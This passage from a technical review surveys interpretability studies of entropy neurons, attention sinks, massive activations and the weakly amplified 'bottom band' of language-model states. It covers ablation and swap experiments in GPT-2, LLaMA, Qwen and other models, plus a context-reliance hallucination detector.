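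The induction heads also seem to act on the neurons indirectly. For five of the six neurons, the heads' outputs contributed little by themselves, and their direct contribution often lowered the neuron's activation instead of raising it. Later components, including one attention head in the last layer and the multilayer perceptrons of layers 8 to 10, contributed much more. Stolfo and colleagues present this part as preliminary and did not trace the full circuit.

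### Answers from retrieved documents

*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same link between induction heads and entropy neurons beyond exact repetition, in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents placed in its prompt. The paper mean-ablated the five heads with the highest induction scores in each model, on correct answers during which those heads had been most active. The entropy neurons' activations fell in the median answer in all three models tested, while ablating five random heads produced a median change near zero. Ablating the entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the generated answers, while ablating random neurons from the same layer changed almost nothing.

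In this account, induction heads lower entropy by promoting the correct token, but they also raise it by increasing the activation of entropy neurons. Ablating the heads raised both the loss and the entropy, so the entropy neurons offset only part of the confidence the heads add. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that this partial offset makes entropy a poor detector of false answers, because a correct answer copied from a document can still have high entropy.

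Their remedy multiplies the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are. On questions answered by Llama-2-13B, this raised the AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one) from 0.62 for the maximum entropy alone to 0.73. On summaries by Llama-2-7B, both methods scored 0.60. The correction uses the attention heads, not the neurons, so we cannot infer from the improvement on questions how much of the problem the entropy neurons cause. Tighidet and colleagues started from the same link between heads and neurons to examine whether entropy neurons affect copying from the context.

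### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Freezing the divisor in a calculation shows what would happen to one prediction if neurons could not change the scale. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to divide by constants at every normalization, which removes this mechanism for all predictions. If entropy neurons work only by changing the divisor, they should have no effect in these models.

They also fine-tuned a control model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in place. They ranked final-layer neurons by the ratio of weight norm to LogitVar in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Medium, neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 ranked highest in all three versions. The singular values of the three unembeddings were also similar. Fine-tuning shrank the effective null space slightly, but the top entropy neuron still wrote mainly into it in every version.

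The neurons' effects were very different. Baroni and colleagues mean-ablated them on 1,000 sequences of text:

| GPT-2 Medium | Weights of the entropy neurons | Effect of ablating them |
|---|---|---|
| Original | large norm, low LogitVar | loss rises for each of the three |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | almost the same | loss changes less than in the original |
| Fine-tuned, constant divisors | almost the same | no measurable change in loss |

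Ablating all three neurons together in the original model lowered the average entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, the same ablation changed neither. This is the clearest evidence that the neurons depend on the divisor, because it doesn't require choosing what to freeze. The result applies to GPT-2, whose null space is nearly exact. In Pythia, where much of the effect seems to bypass the divisor, removing LayerNorm should leave some of the neurons' influence intact.

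With a constant divisor, a write into the null space hardly changes the loss, so the loss provides almost no gradient that would alter the large neurons making these writes, even if they no longer have a function. Weight decay does shrink their weights, but at the settings used for GPT-2 Medium its direct effect over 500 steps would be well under 1%. The weights are therefore expected to change little in a short fine-tuning run, and their stability is weak evidence about whether the neurons still matter.

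Baroni and colleagues conclude that the disabled entropy neurons are not the only cause of overconfidence in the models without LayerNorm. When they ablated the top three entropy neurons in the GPT-2 Small control model, its average entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, at about 2.785, but the losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2%. The ablation thus reproduced the average shift in confidence without reproducing the errors that come with it.

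In GPT-2 XL, the largest model, ablating the top three entropy neurons moved confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. Removing LayerNorm also affected its confidence much less. Average entropy fell only from 2.396 to 2.381, and was 2.358 in the control model. Ranking neurons by their weights identifies those that can change LayerNorm's divisor, but not whether they usually lengthen or shorten the state.

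### After instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

All of these experiments used models trained mainly to predict text. Companies train chat models further, first on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. This post-training changes how confident a model is, and entropy neurons are an obvious candidate for the cause.

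Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions in the Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. They identified entropy neurons by taking the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weight norms and selecting the ten with the lowest LogitVar. These neurons largely overlapped between each base model and its post-trained versions, and the shared ones had very similar ratios of weight norm to the logarithm of LogitVar. They concluded that entropy neurons cannot explain the differences in confidence between base and post-trained models.

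The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The weights show which neurons could act on the divisor, but a neuron's effect also depends on its activation, and post-training could change the layers that drive it. In the GPT-2 control model, ordinary fine-tuning kept the same entropy neurons but weakened their effect. In the GPT-2 model without LayerNorm, the same neurons had no effect. Comparing weights alone would not have revealed either change. Du and colleagues do establish that post-training doesn't create a new set of entropy neurons or dismantle the old one.

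The different ways of selecting neurons add to the uncertainty:

| Study | Selection in the final layer | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | large norm and low LogitVar | 6 |
| Baroni and colleagues | highest ratio of norm to LogitVar | 3 |
| Du and colleagues | largest quarter by norm, then lowest LogitVar | 10 |
| Kuleshova and colleagues | lowest LogitVar, any norm | 15 or 30 |

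These rules use only the weights. The last one can also pick small neurons, which hardly change the length of the state, so few of the neurons it selects may act through the divisor.

Reinforcement learning makes the question more pressing because it changes confidence so much. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) measures the entropy of the answer's first token, whose distribution depends only on the prompt, so training stages can be compared fairly. This entropy fell steadily during reinforcement learning. When the training data were split by reward, the high-reward group ended with much lower first-token entropy than the low-reward group.

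*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them. This overconfidence worsened when the training objective also rewarded low entropy.

These are measurements of the models' outputs, and several internal changes could produce them. The entropy neurons may have become less active, making the state shorter and the logits larger. The earlier layers may write larger logit differences that the neurons no longer offset. Or the neurons may push toward higher entropy as much as before, but against a much stronger signal. To tell these apart, one would run the base model and its reinforcement-learned version on the same text, record the neurons' activations and the divisor, and clip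 the neurons in both. If clipping changed the entropy far less after training, the neurons would have lost part of their effect on the model's confidence, even though they were still in its weights.

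## Attention sinks and the first token

Entropy neurons use the effective null space in the last layer. The LLaMA-2 models also use the bottom band from the first few layers onwards. Attention heads put unneeded attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. This token's state lies almost entirely inside the band.

### Why attention needs somewhere to go

An attention head at position $t$ gives a score $s_{tj}$ to every position $j$ up to and including its own, by comparing a query vector from $t$ with a key vector from $j$. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head adds a weighted sum to the residual stream:

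$$a_{tj}=\frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{i\le t}e^{s_{ti}}},\qquad o_t=\sum_{j\le t}a_{tj}\,W_{OV}\,\tilde x_j .$$

Here $\tilde x_j$ is the normalized state at position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is the head's matrix that turns this state into the value the head copies.

A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. A position with a fairly high score and a value close to zero lets the head add almost nothing in that case, while a strong match can still outweigh it. Suppose a head copies information from negations, and the text so far has three tokens, none of them a negation. If all three score 0, the head adds the average of three irrelevant values. If there is also a position that always scores 5 and has a value close to zero, that position gets 98% of the weight, and the head adds almost nothing. If one of the three tokens is "not" and scores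 8, it gets 95% of the weight, and the head copies it nearly in full.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's hidden state has a much larger norm than those of other tokens, while its keys and values have smaller norms. The first token attracts attention because its key has nearly the same direction as the queries. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks help keep a model from mixing information across tokens too much.

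Cancedda adds the condition that whatever heads copy from the sink should interfere as little as possible with the next-token probabilities. A vector's position in the bottom band does not guarantee this, because the head adds $W_{OV}\tilde x_j$ rather than $\tilde x_j$ itself, and $W_{OV}$ could turn a vector in the band into one that the unembedding amplifies strongly. The short value vectors are more direct evidence that the copied content has little effect.

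### A long vector inside the bottom band

Cancedda began with a different idea, that models might use the least amplified directions to store long-range features of a text without interfering with the next prediction. Some attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) have weights that write mainly into these directions. But these components could also have been useless, and training could have moved their output to where it did little harm. In that case, deleting the output should barely change the loss.

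To delete it in steps, Cancedda used the twenty equal bands of singular directions. Let the columns of $V_{j:k}$ be the directions in bands $j$ to $k$, where band 1 has the largest singular values and band 20 is the bottom band. The filter

$$\Phi_k=V_{1:k}V_{1:k}^\top$$

keeps the first $k$ bands of a vector and deletes the rest. The filters are nested, so each one keeps everything that the previous one kept and adds a band, and $\Phi_{19}$ deletes only the bottom band. Cancedda applied them to the output of one MLP at a time, or to the whole residual stream after one layer, and compared them with filters on random directions. The text sample had 405 English web prompts with 13,268 tokens in total.

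In LLaMA-2 13B, which has 40 layers numbered from 0, filtering the MLPs of layers 0 and 3 raised the loss far more than filtering any other MLP. For layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter let through the bottom band, which contains 5% of the directions, so the part of this MLP's output that the model depends on lies in that band.

This is because the MLP writes a very long vector at the first token, which in these models is a special marker that opens every text. The vector lies almost entirely in the bottom band. It stays in the residual stream until the last few layers, where MLPs and attention heads replace it with the prediction for the next token. If they left it in, it would flatten the prediction at that position through the scale route.

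The other two LLaMA-2 models behave similarly. In the 7B model, the layer 1 MLP writes the vector, and in the 70B model, the MLPs of layers 2 and 8 build it in two steps. In the 7B and 13B models, but not the 70B model, the vector also lies in the weakest singular directions of the embedding matrix, which holds the tokens' initial vectors.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found the same components without using the unembedding. They tracked the largest coordinates of the state through the network to find the layers where they jump and fall. In LLaMA-2 13B, the jump comes from the MLP of layer 3. The fall comes from the MLP of layer 38 and the attention heads of layer 39, the last layer, in agreement with Cancedda's description.

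### Separating the first token from the others

Filtering the whole residual stream changes every position, so the rise in loss could come from anywhere in the text. Cancedda used two more tests to locate it. The swap test exchanges the part of each state that the filter would delete with the same part of the state at the same position and layer in a different prompt. The first token can attend only to itself and is the same marker in every prompt, so its state is also the same in every prompt and the swap leaves it unchanged. The other test filters only the first token.

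| Test in LLaMA-2 13B | First token | Other positions | Effect on the loss of including the bottom band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter all positions | loses the band | lose the band | large rise |
| Swap between prompts | unchanged | receive another prompt's band content | no abrupt rise |
| Filter the first token only | loses the band | unchanged | large rise |

Cancedda concludes that the band's primary function is to make attention sinks possible. The evidence is strong for the first token, since changing that position alone produces the damage.

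The swap is weaker evidence that the band is unused at other positions. Band content from another prompt has roughly the usual norm and keeps whatever all texts have in common, so the swap removes only what is specific to one text. The prompts also averaged only 33 tokens, which leaves little room for long-range features to matter. Finally, Cancedda intervened after a single layer. The model writes the first token's vector once or twice and then only carries it along, so one deletion removes it for the rest of the network, whereas later layers may rewrite what a swap disturbs at other positions. Kuleshova and colleagues swapped the band over four consecutive layers and found that other positions use it in two newer models.

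### Dropping other directions and keeping the sink

If the first token's vector accounts for most of the damage, a filter that spares the bottom band should be able to delete a good deal else. Cancedda therefore defined

$$\Omega_k=V_{1:k}V_{1:k}^\top+V_{20:20}V_{20:20}^\top ,$$

which keeps the first $k$ bands and the bottom one. Applied to LLaMA-2 13B after layer 12, $\Omega_{14}$ deletes five bands, or 1,280 of the 5,120 directions. The loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

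An increase of 0.27 nats still means that the model gives the actual next token about 24% less probability on average (geometric mean). That is small for deleting a quarter of the directions, but they were deleted at only one layer, and the 27 layers after it can write into them again. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could do without these directions at every layer. The pattern held on code (117 prompts, 14,641 tokens) and in the 7B and 70B models.

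The generated text shows the difference more plainly. Cancedda gave the 13B model a prompt about flights to see grizzly bears in Alaska and filtered the residual stream after layer 3, keeping 90% of the directions. When the filter deleted directions that are weak in both the embedding and the unembedding, the model wrote strings of single letters and numbers. Deleting random directions made it repeat one sentence about "the most beautiful thing". With the sink preserved, it wrote a coherent passage about the size and weight of grizzly bears.

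Cancedda suggests that the repetition comes from heads that normally switch off but copy from earlier tokens when there is no sink. The toy head above behaves similarly without its extra position. But the random filter also produced repetition in this example, so repetition alone is not a reliable sign of a missing sink.

### Tokens that attract attention without resembling the first

Some tokens later in a text also receive attention from many positions, which shows up as bright vertical bars in plots of attention weights. Cancedda guessed that these tokens were extra sinks whose states resemble the first token's.

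To test this, Cancedda collected cases in layers 4 and above where a token received an average attention above 0.018 from the tokens after it, with a variance below 0.01. This gave 12,236 of 404,748 token-layer combinations, or 3%. The threshold is low, since equal attention in a 33-token prompt would give each token about 0.03 at the last position. These tokens still stand out because the first token takes so much of the total attention.

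From about layer 13 onwards, the bottom band holds a clearly larger share of these tokens' states than of the average state. But their cosine similarity with the first token's state is close to zero, as it is for other tokens, so they rely on the band without copying the first token's vector. Cancedda left open whether they are sinks that use a different part of the band or do something else.

Later work has found many additional sinks, of the kind Cancedda expected. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that, in long reasoning texts, tokens that attract a lot of attention have states pointing in nearly the same direction as the first token's. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, some of these tokens look ordinary until the MLP of layer 22 turns them into sinks, and they remain sinks for 2 to 22 layers. The first token's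 sink is weakest in the middle layers, where the new ones appear. The Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ families have such late sinks, but LLaMA-2 7B Chat has only sinks that form together with the first token's.

Rotation experiments also give causal evidence that the direction matters. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that rotating the states of two mid-sequence sinks away from the first token's direction stopped them from being sinks, and that rotating an ordinary token's state towards that direction made it a sink. The sink does not have to be the first token. *House of Cards* (2024) finds that the extreme values in Mistral-7B appear at the first full stop when the text has no opening marker, and at the marker when it has one.

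None of this explains Cancedda's bars. Wong and colleagues searched eleven model families for tokens whose cosine similarity with the first token exceeds 0.95, so their search would miss tokens with a similarity near zero. It would be useful to measure the length of the bar tokens' value vectors, since short vectors would suggest additional sinks and vectors of normal length would suggest that heads read information there.

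### How newer models produce the vector

Most research since 2024 describes the first token's vector by its coordinates instead of its singular directions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) gave the extreme values of some coordinates their usual name. In LLaMA-2 7B, a few coordinates of two tokens take such values early in the network, and those two tokens receive most of the attention from the next layer on.

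Sun and colleagues found that whether a token produces massive activations depends far more on its being first in the text than on which token it is. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. The first token attends only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. This pushes very different tokens towards one direction, which an early MLP amplifies.

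The MLPs in these models multiply two linear functions of the state, one of which first passes through a smooth gate, so for large inputs their output grows with the square of the input. Sun and colleagues explain the amplification by assuming that the gate leaves its input nearly unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that this assumption holds approximately in only one of the six models they examined.

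They trace the effect to a single coordinate of the MLP's input, which is coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. At the first token of one sample text, this coordinate had a value of 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. They then fed the MLP random vectors. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest value into coordinate 894, but not when they moved it into either of two other coordinates.

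Normalization then makes the first-token states of different texts nearly identical. Suppose two texts open with different words whose states are perpendicular and 3 units long, and an MLP adds the same vector to both, 100 units long and perpendicular to each state. Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.999. Because each attention layer normalizes the state before reading it, the heads receive nearly the same vector in every text, and their queries can match the nearly constant key computed from it.

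Whether this vector lies in the bottom band of a newer model depends on a few columns of the unembedding. If nearly all the vector's length is in coordinate $i$, adding a unit of the vector moves the logits by the length of the $i$-th column of the folded and centred matrix. If that column is very short, the coordinate must lie mostly along weak singular directions. Sun and colleagues and Mao and colleagues work with coordinates, so their results support Cancedda's account of how the vector forms but don't establish that it lies in the bottom band in models other than LLaMA-2.

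### Models with weaker sinks or none

An attention sink does not require an extremely long vector. Sun and colleagues trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. In the table, perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and the sink ratio measures how many heads concentrate their attention on the first token.

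| Variant | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by a function of single coordinates | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention with a learned gate on every output coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

Extra normalization shrinks the massive activations to a seventh of their size but leaves the attention sinks in place. A gate that depends on the current state nearly eliminates both, because it can switch a head off directly. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two occur together only because of the standard design, and that models can do without either.

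Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, give the extreme values a more important role. When they capped the activations of a 2-billion-parameter model at 100 or less, training diverged. Replacing normalization with a coordinate-wise function did not hurt performance in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but in theirs it raised the loss from 1.96 to 2.22 at the only learning rate that worked. The two groups used different model sizes and training settings, which may explain the conflict. Both groups agree that a model with explicit gates needs the extreme values much less. With gated attention, Qiu and colleagues could cap activations at 10 and the loss rose by only 0.003.

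Qiu and colleagues also compared released models. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 have attention sinks and massive activations at the first token. Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, has weaker sinks and no activation above 38.5. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has learned sinks built into its attention, and it has no sinks or massive activations at its real tokens.

All four models nevertheless have what Qiu and colleagues call residual sinks, a few coordinates that are unusually large at almost every token. In a model they trained themselves, the normalization's learned weight for such a coordinate fell to 0.004, while most weights stayed near 1, so the coordinate acts almost only through the divisor. If it makes up a fraction $r$ of the state's length and its learned weight is at most $\epsilon$ times the largest weight $\gamma_{\max}$, the root mean square of the normalized state is at most

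$$\gamma_{\max}\sqrt{1-r^2+\epsilon^2r^2} .$$

For tiny $\epsilon$ the square root is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, the same factor by which null-space content of that size shrinks the logits.

Residual sinks may fill the near-zero directions of the Qwen3 models, which Xu traced to coordinates where the final-normalization weight is close to zero. The content of these directions varies between documents, as it must if the model uses it to rescale the rest of the state. Nobody has yet checked whether residual sinks occupy the same coordinates. Checking would require only the released weights and a few texts. If the coordinates match, a model without attention sinks could still keep a large part of its final state in directions that the unembedding ignores.

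## Whether the subspace carries information from the context

Weakly amplified directions could serve as a model's working memory. A layer could write information about the text into them, and an attention head in a later layer could read it, with little effect on the next-token scores. Cancedda set out to test this idea and found the attention sink instead. Most of the evidence about later positions comes from newer models.

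The singular values of the unembedding don't limit what an attention head can read, because each head has its own query, key and value matrices. A direction like the second coordinate of the toy model, which moves the logits by 0.24 per unit, could move a head's attention scores by 10 per unit.

Storing information in these directions still shrinks the rest of the state, because it lengthens the state and every layer normalizes the state before reading it. Kuleshova and colleagues found that the bottom band holds 58% of the final state's length in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 77% in Qwen3-8B. At 77%, normalization shrinks the rest of the state to 64% of the size it would have without the band. The band also supplied 25% of the length of the logit vector in the Llama model and 11% in the Qwen model, and Xu found that its content changes the prediction.

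A classifier trained on the band can show that the band contains information about the context. To show that the model uses this information, one has to change the band's content and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Even then, the band is special only if the same test on another subspace has a weaker effect.

### Swapping the band while a model copies

Kuleshova and colleagues intervened on the band directly. They generated 128 sequences of 64 random tokens and repeated each sequence once. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning to guess from, so a model can predict the repeat only by copying the original, which models normally do almost perfectly.

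At four consecutive layers, they replaced the part of each state in the bottom band (205 of 4,096 directions) with the same part from a different sequence at the same position, then rescaled the state to its original length. The components in the other 95% of directions still came from the original sequence. They left the first token unchanged, so the attention sink stayed in place.

In Qwen3-8B, the swap reduced copying accuracy almost to zero for windows starting anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20, with drops of up to 95%. Swapping narrower bands of 64 and 128 directions also impaired copying, and wider bands impaired it more. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy dropped less.

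Copying could simply be fragile, so that any large disturbance breaks it. Kuleshova and colleagues checked the models' loss on four ordinary text collections. In most windows it stayed close to normal and below the loss of a much smaller model from the same family. They also built a control for each window in three steps:

1. They measured the loss on 128 passages of encyclopedia text while swapping the bottom band.
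2. They took a group of directions centred on the middle of the spectrum and widened it until swapping it gave the same loss to within 0.01 nats.
3. They swapped that middle group in the copying test.

If copying broke down only as part of a general decline, the two swaps should hurt it equally. In Qwen3-8B, the middle swap left copying largely intact in the same windows, even though the middle group was usually much wider than the band. In layers 16 to 19, the middle group covered 3,690 of the 4,096 directions, so the remaining 406, half of them in the band, were nearly enough for copying. In layers 8 to 11 and 20 to 23, it had 205 directions, the same number as the band.

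The control is less clear in the Llama model. In layers 24 to 27, the middle swap, with 1,426 directions, raised the loss on the repeated tokens more than the band swap did, although the band swap still reduced accuracy more. Kuleshova and colleagues excluded the first and last four layers from the main comparison because swaps there cause broader damage. In the last four layers, the loss rose sharply in both models, as expected if the band's content reaches the logits.

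These results are evidence that the models use the band, and in Qwen3-8B they also show that the band matters more than the middle of the spectrum. They don't show what the band contains. An induction head needs a record at each position of the token before it to find the token to copy. If that record were in the band, the swap would replace it with one from the wrong sequence, and the head would find no match. The band might instead hold the identity of the token to copy, or a signal that switches copying heads on.

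Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that models use the band to influence attention heads, but they did not trace the circuit. Recording where the induction heads attend during the swap would help locate the damage. If the heads still attended to the right token, the swap would have to be damaging what they copy from it or how later layers use the copied information.

### Answers from a passage and answers from memory

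Copying random tokens is an artificial task, so Kuleshova and colleagues also tested models on questions. In NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, each question comes with a passage that supports a false answer. One NQ-Swap passage describes the actor who played Crocodile Dundee but calls him Gyanendra of Nepal. The model's answer is Gyanendra if it uses the passage and Paul Hogan if it relies on what it learned in training. For comparison, three sets of yes/no questions without a passage, such as "Is the city of Tokyo in Japan?", test memory alone.

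Because real prompts differ in length, they shuffled the band's content among the positions of one prompt instead of swapping it between prompts, again leaving the first token unchanged. Each state therefore received the band content of another word in the same text. As a control, they chose a new middle group with the same loss on encyclopedia text. The table gives the share of examples in which the model assigned a lower loss to the target answer than to the alternative. The target is the passage's answer in the first two rows and the true answer in the others.

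| Layers 20 to 23 | Qwen3-8B, intact | Middle shuffled | Band shuffled | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, intact | Middle shuffled | Band shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA (passage) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities (memory) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports (memory) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
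| Celebrities (memory) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In Qwen3-8B, shuffling the band makes the model much less likely to follow the passage but hardly affects recall, while shuffling the middle impairs recall more than use of the passage. This is stronger evidence than a drop in one task, because both interventions would impair a task that was merely harder. The Llama model doesn't show this pattern, since shuffling the middle does little harm to either task.

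The results depend on the choice of layers. In layers 16 to 19, the preference for the passage's answer on NQ-Swap fell to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and to 0.54 in the Llama model, a larger effect on Llama than in the main test. The middle shuffle also did much more damage to Qwen3-8B in these layers, lowering recall to between 0.55 and 0.63 and use of the passage on NQ-Swap to 0.61.

The effect also grows steadily with the number of directions shuffled. In layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B, shuffling the bottom 32 directions lowered the NQ-Swap preference from 0.88 to 0.76, 64 directions lowered it to 0.63, 128 to 0.37 and 205 to 0.22. So the effect does not come only from the model's two near-zero directions, and there is no sign in these figures that it stops at 205. The control group for these layers ended 519 directions short of the band, so the test did not cover the band's nearest neighbours. Shuffling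 the next 205 directions would show whether the bottom 5% is a meaningful boundary for context use.

Under the band shuffle, the model seems to lose the passage's answer and fall back on whatever is generally plausible, rather than switch to its memory. Kuleshova and colleagues also scored a distractor, a plausible answer found neither in the passage nor in the model's memory. The losses of the remembered answer and the distractor fell almost identically. The injected names are often absurd, so a model that had lost track of the passage should prefer the alternative in well over half of cases, and a score below 0.5, such as 0.22, does not require a mechanism that favours memory.

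The design leaves room for doubt because the memory questions are short and need only "yes" or "no", while the passage questions need a name from a long text. Shuffling could do more damage in long prompts regardless of where the answer comes from. Putting an irrelevant passage before the memory questions would make the comparison fairer.

Rescaling can also shrink the part of the state outside the band. Suppose a state has length 3 inside the band and 4 outside, for a total length of 5, and the shuffle gives it a band component of length 8. The new state has length 8.9, and rescaling it to 5 reduces the part outside the band from 4 to 2.2. In LLaMA-2 the band's share varies widely between positions, so mismatches like this may be common. Shrinkage is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since recall survived, but a shuffle that also matched the length of the band component would rule out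 any contribution from it.

### Why the average loss missed this

Cancedda's earlier swap between prompts, which also left the first token intact, caused no abrupt rise in loss. This is compatible with the findings of Kuleshova and colleagues, who measured copying, which Cancedda did not, and who also found that the loss on ordinary text barely moved in most windows.

An average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on a few tokens. If one token in fifty depends on copying and a swap raises the loss on each of those tokens by 2 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.04 nats. That rise would be hard to notice on Cancedda's prompts, where LLaMA-2 13B had an average loss of about 2.5. In the repeated sequences, nearly every token of the second half depends on copying, so the same effect would raise the average loss over that half by nearly 2 nats.

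The earlier test also used short prompts and single-layer swaps, which made damage less likely, and an older model, LLaMA-2 13B. The Llama and Qwen results differ so much from each other that LLaMA-2 might rely on the band less than either model does. Running the repeated-token test on LLaMA-2 13B would show how much of the disagreement comes from the model and how much from the measure.

### The band's share of the state as a detector

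If models read context from the band, making its content larger should strengthen their use of the context. Kuleshova and colleagues tested this in layers 20 to 23 by changing the balance between the band component $h_{\text{band}}$ and the rest of the state $h_{\text{rest}}$:

$$\hat h=(1+\alpha)\,h_{\text{band}}+(1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{rest}} ,$$

followed by rescaling to the original length. For a state with 3 units of length in the band and 4 outside, $\alpha=0.2$ raises the band's share of the length from 60% to 75%. To shrink the band, they exchanged the two factors.

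Both models followed the passage more often when the band was scaled up and less often when it was scaled down. The gain persisted at every strength in Qwen3-8B, but in the Llama model it peaked around $\alpha=0.2$ and then declined. Scaling up the middle group had little effect in Qwen3-8B and made the Llama model follow the passage less. Since scaling adds no new content, the result suggests that later layers respond to the magnitude of the band's existing content.

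This led Kuleshova and colleagues to build a detector for answers that contradict or go beyond a source text. It relies mainly on the band's share of the state's length, which they call the "dark matter ratio". They treat a high share as a sign that the model is relying on the context. A second measure, taken from earlier work, is how much the multilayer perceptrons change the prediction. It is computed by applying the logit lens before and after each perceptron and comparing the two distributions. They treat a large change as a sign that the model is relying on memory. A token's risk score is the second measure, summed over a set of layers, minus a multiple of the band's share at one layer. An answer's score is the average over its tokens.

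The detector needs only one run of the model and no trained classifier, although it has settings to tune on a validation set. On questions answered from retrieved documents, its AUROC was 0.77 for Mistral-7B, 0.71 for Llama-2-7B and 0.72 for Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.72, 0.63 and 0.66 for a method based on attention maps. The detector's scores were lower on news summaries, at 0.58 to 0.66, and ranged from 0.65 to 0.71 across six models on one-sentence summaries.

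The band's share usually accounts for most of the detector's performance. On the document questions, it scored 0.77, 0.72 and 0.72 without the memory measure, matching or slightly exceeding the full detector. On one-sentence summaries with Llama-3.1-8B, however, the band's share alone scored 0.61, and adding it to the memory measure, which doesn't use the band, left that measure's score unchanged at 0.65.

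Kuleshova and colleagues compared the share in the bottom 64 directions with the share in 64 middle directions and 64 random ones. On document questions with Llama-2-7B, the AUROC was 0.72 for the bottom directions, 0.50 for the middle and 0.52 for the random ones, and the other comparisons gave similar results. The random result is close to what one should expect whatever the model does, because a random subspace of 64 out of 4,096 directions contains about 12.5% of the length of almost any state. Its share therefore hardly varies and can't separate good answers from bad ones. The comparison shows that the *length* of the content is informative only in the weakly amplified directions. A classifier that reads the coordinates in the middle subspace might do better.

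The share is also an indirect measure. It falls when the band component shrinks, but also when layers write a strong prediction elsewhere in the state. The memory measure tracks strong writes by the perceptrons, so the two measures may partly record the same event, which would explain why combining them seldom helps much. The detector shows that the band's size correlates with reliance on the context, but the swaps are much better evidence that information passes through the band.

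### Last-layer neurons and copied answers

A final-layer neuron writes after the last attention layer, so no head can read its output. Entropy neurons therefore can't store context for later use, although they may affect whether the model gives an answer from the context. Stolfo and colleagues found that induction heads activate some entropy neurons, and Tighidet and colleagues asked whether entropy neurons suppress copying from the context.

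Their prompts state a falsehood and then repeat the opening, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy", recall "France", or produce something else. For each fact, they used the three false objects the model gave the lowest probability, so that it could not have learned the association in training. They selected final-layer neurons with a low LogitVar and a large part of their output weights in the effective null space. In Phi-1.5, 12 of 8,192 neurons met these criteria. They then set these neurons to their average activation and recorded how the answers changed. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of other neurons in the same layer.

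| Model | Answers that changed type | Random sets with a smaller effect | "Neither" answers that became copies | Same, average of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 98% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% |

The changes are small overall, but in four models, answers that were neither copied nor recalled became copies several times more often than under random ablations. In one example, Phi-1.5 switched its completion of "Kentucky's official language is" from "English" to "Japanese", the false answer in the prompt.

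Such switches from memory to copying are rarer than Tighidet and colleagues suggest when they describe a balance between the two sources. In Phi-1.5, ablating the neurons turned 0.4% of recalled answers into copies, compared with 0.2% for random sets. The difference was clearer in Mistral-7B, at 2.2% compared with 0.6%. In the other three models, the ablation converted fewer recalled answers than random ablations did. So the neurons mostly suppress copying where the model had no firm answer.

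The result also depends on the replacement value. Using the median activation instead of the mean reduced the share of changed answers in Llama-3-8B from 0.5% to 0.1%, and that 0.1% exceeded the share for only 84% of random sets. Setting the neurons three standard deviations above their mean changed 99.5% of that model's answers, but this reflects the size of the disturbance more than how the model normally uses the neurons.

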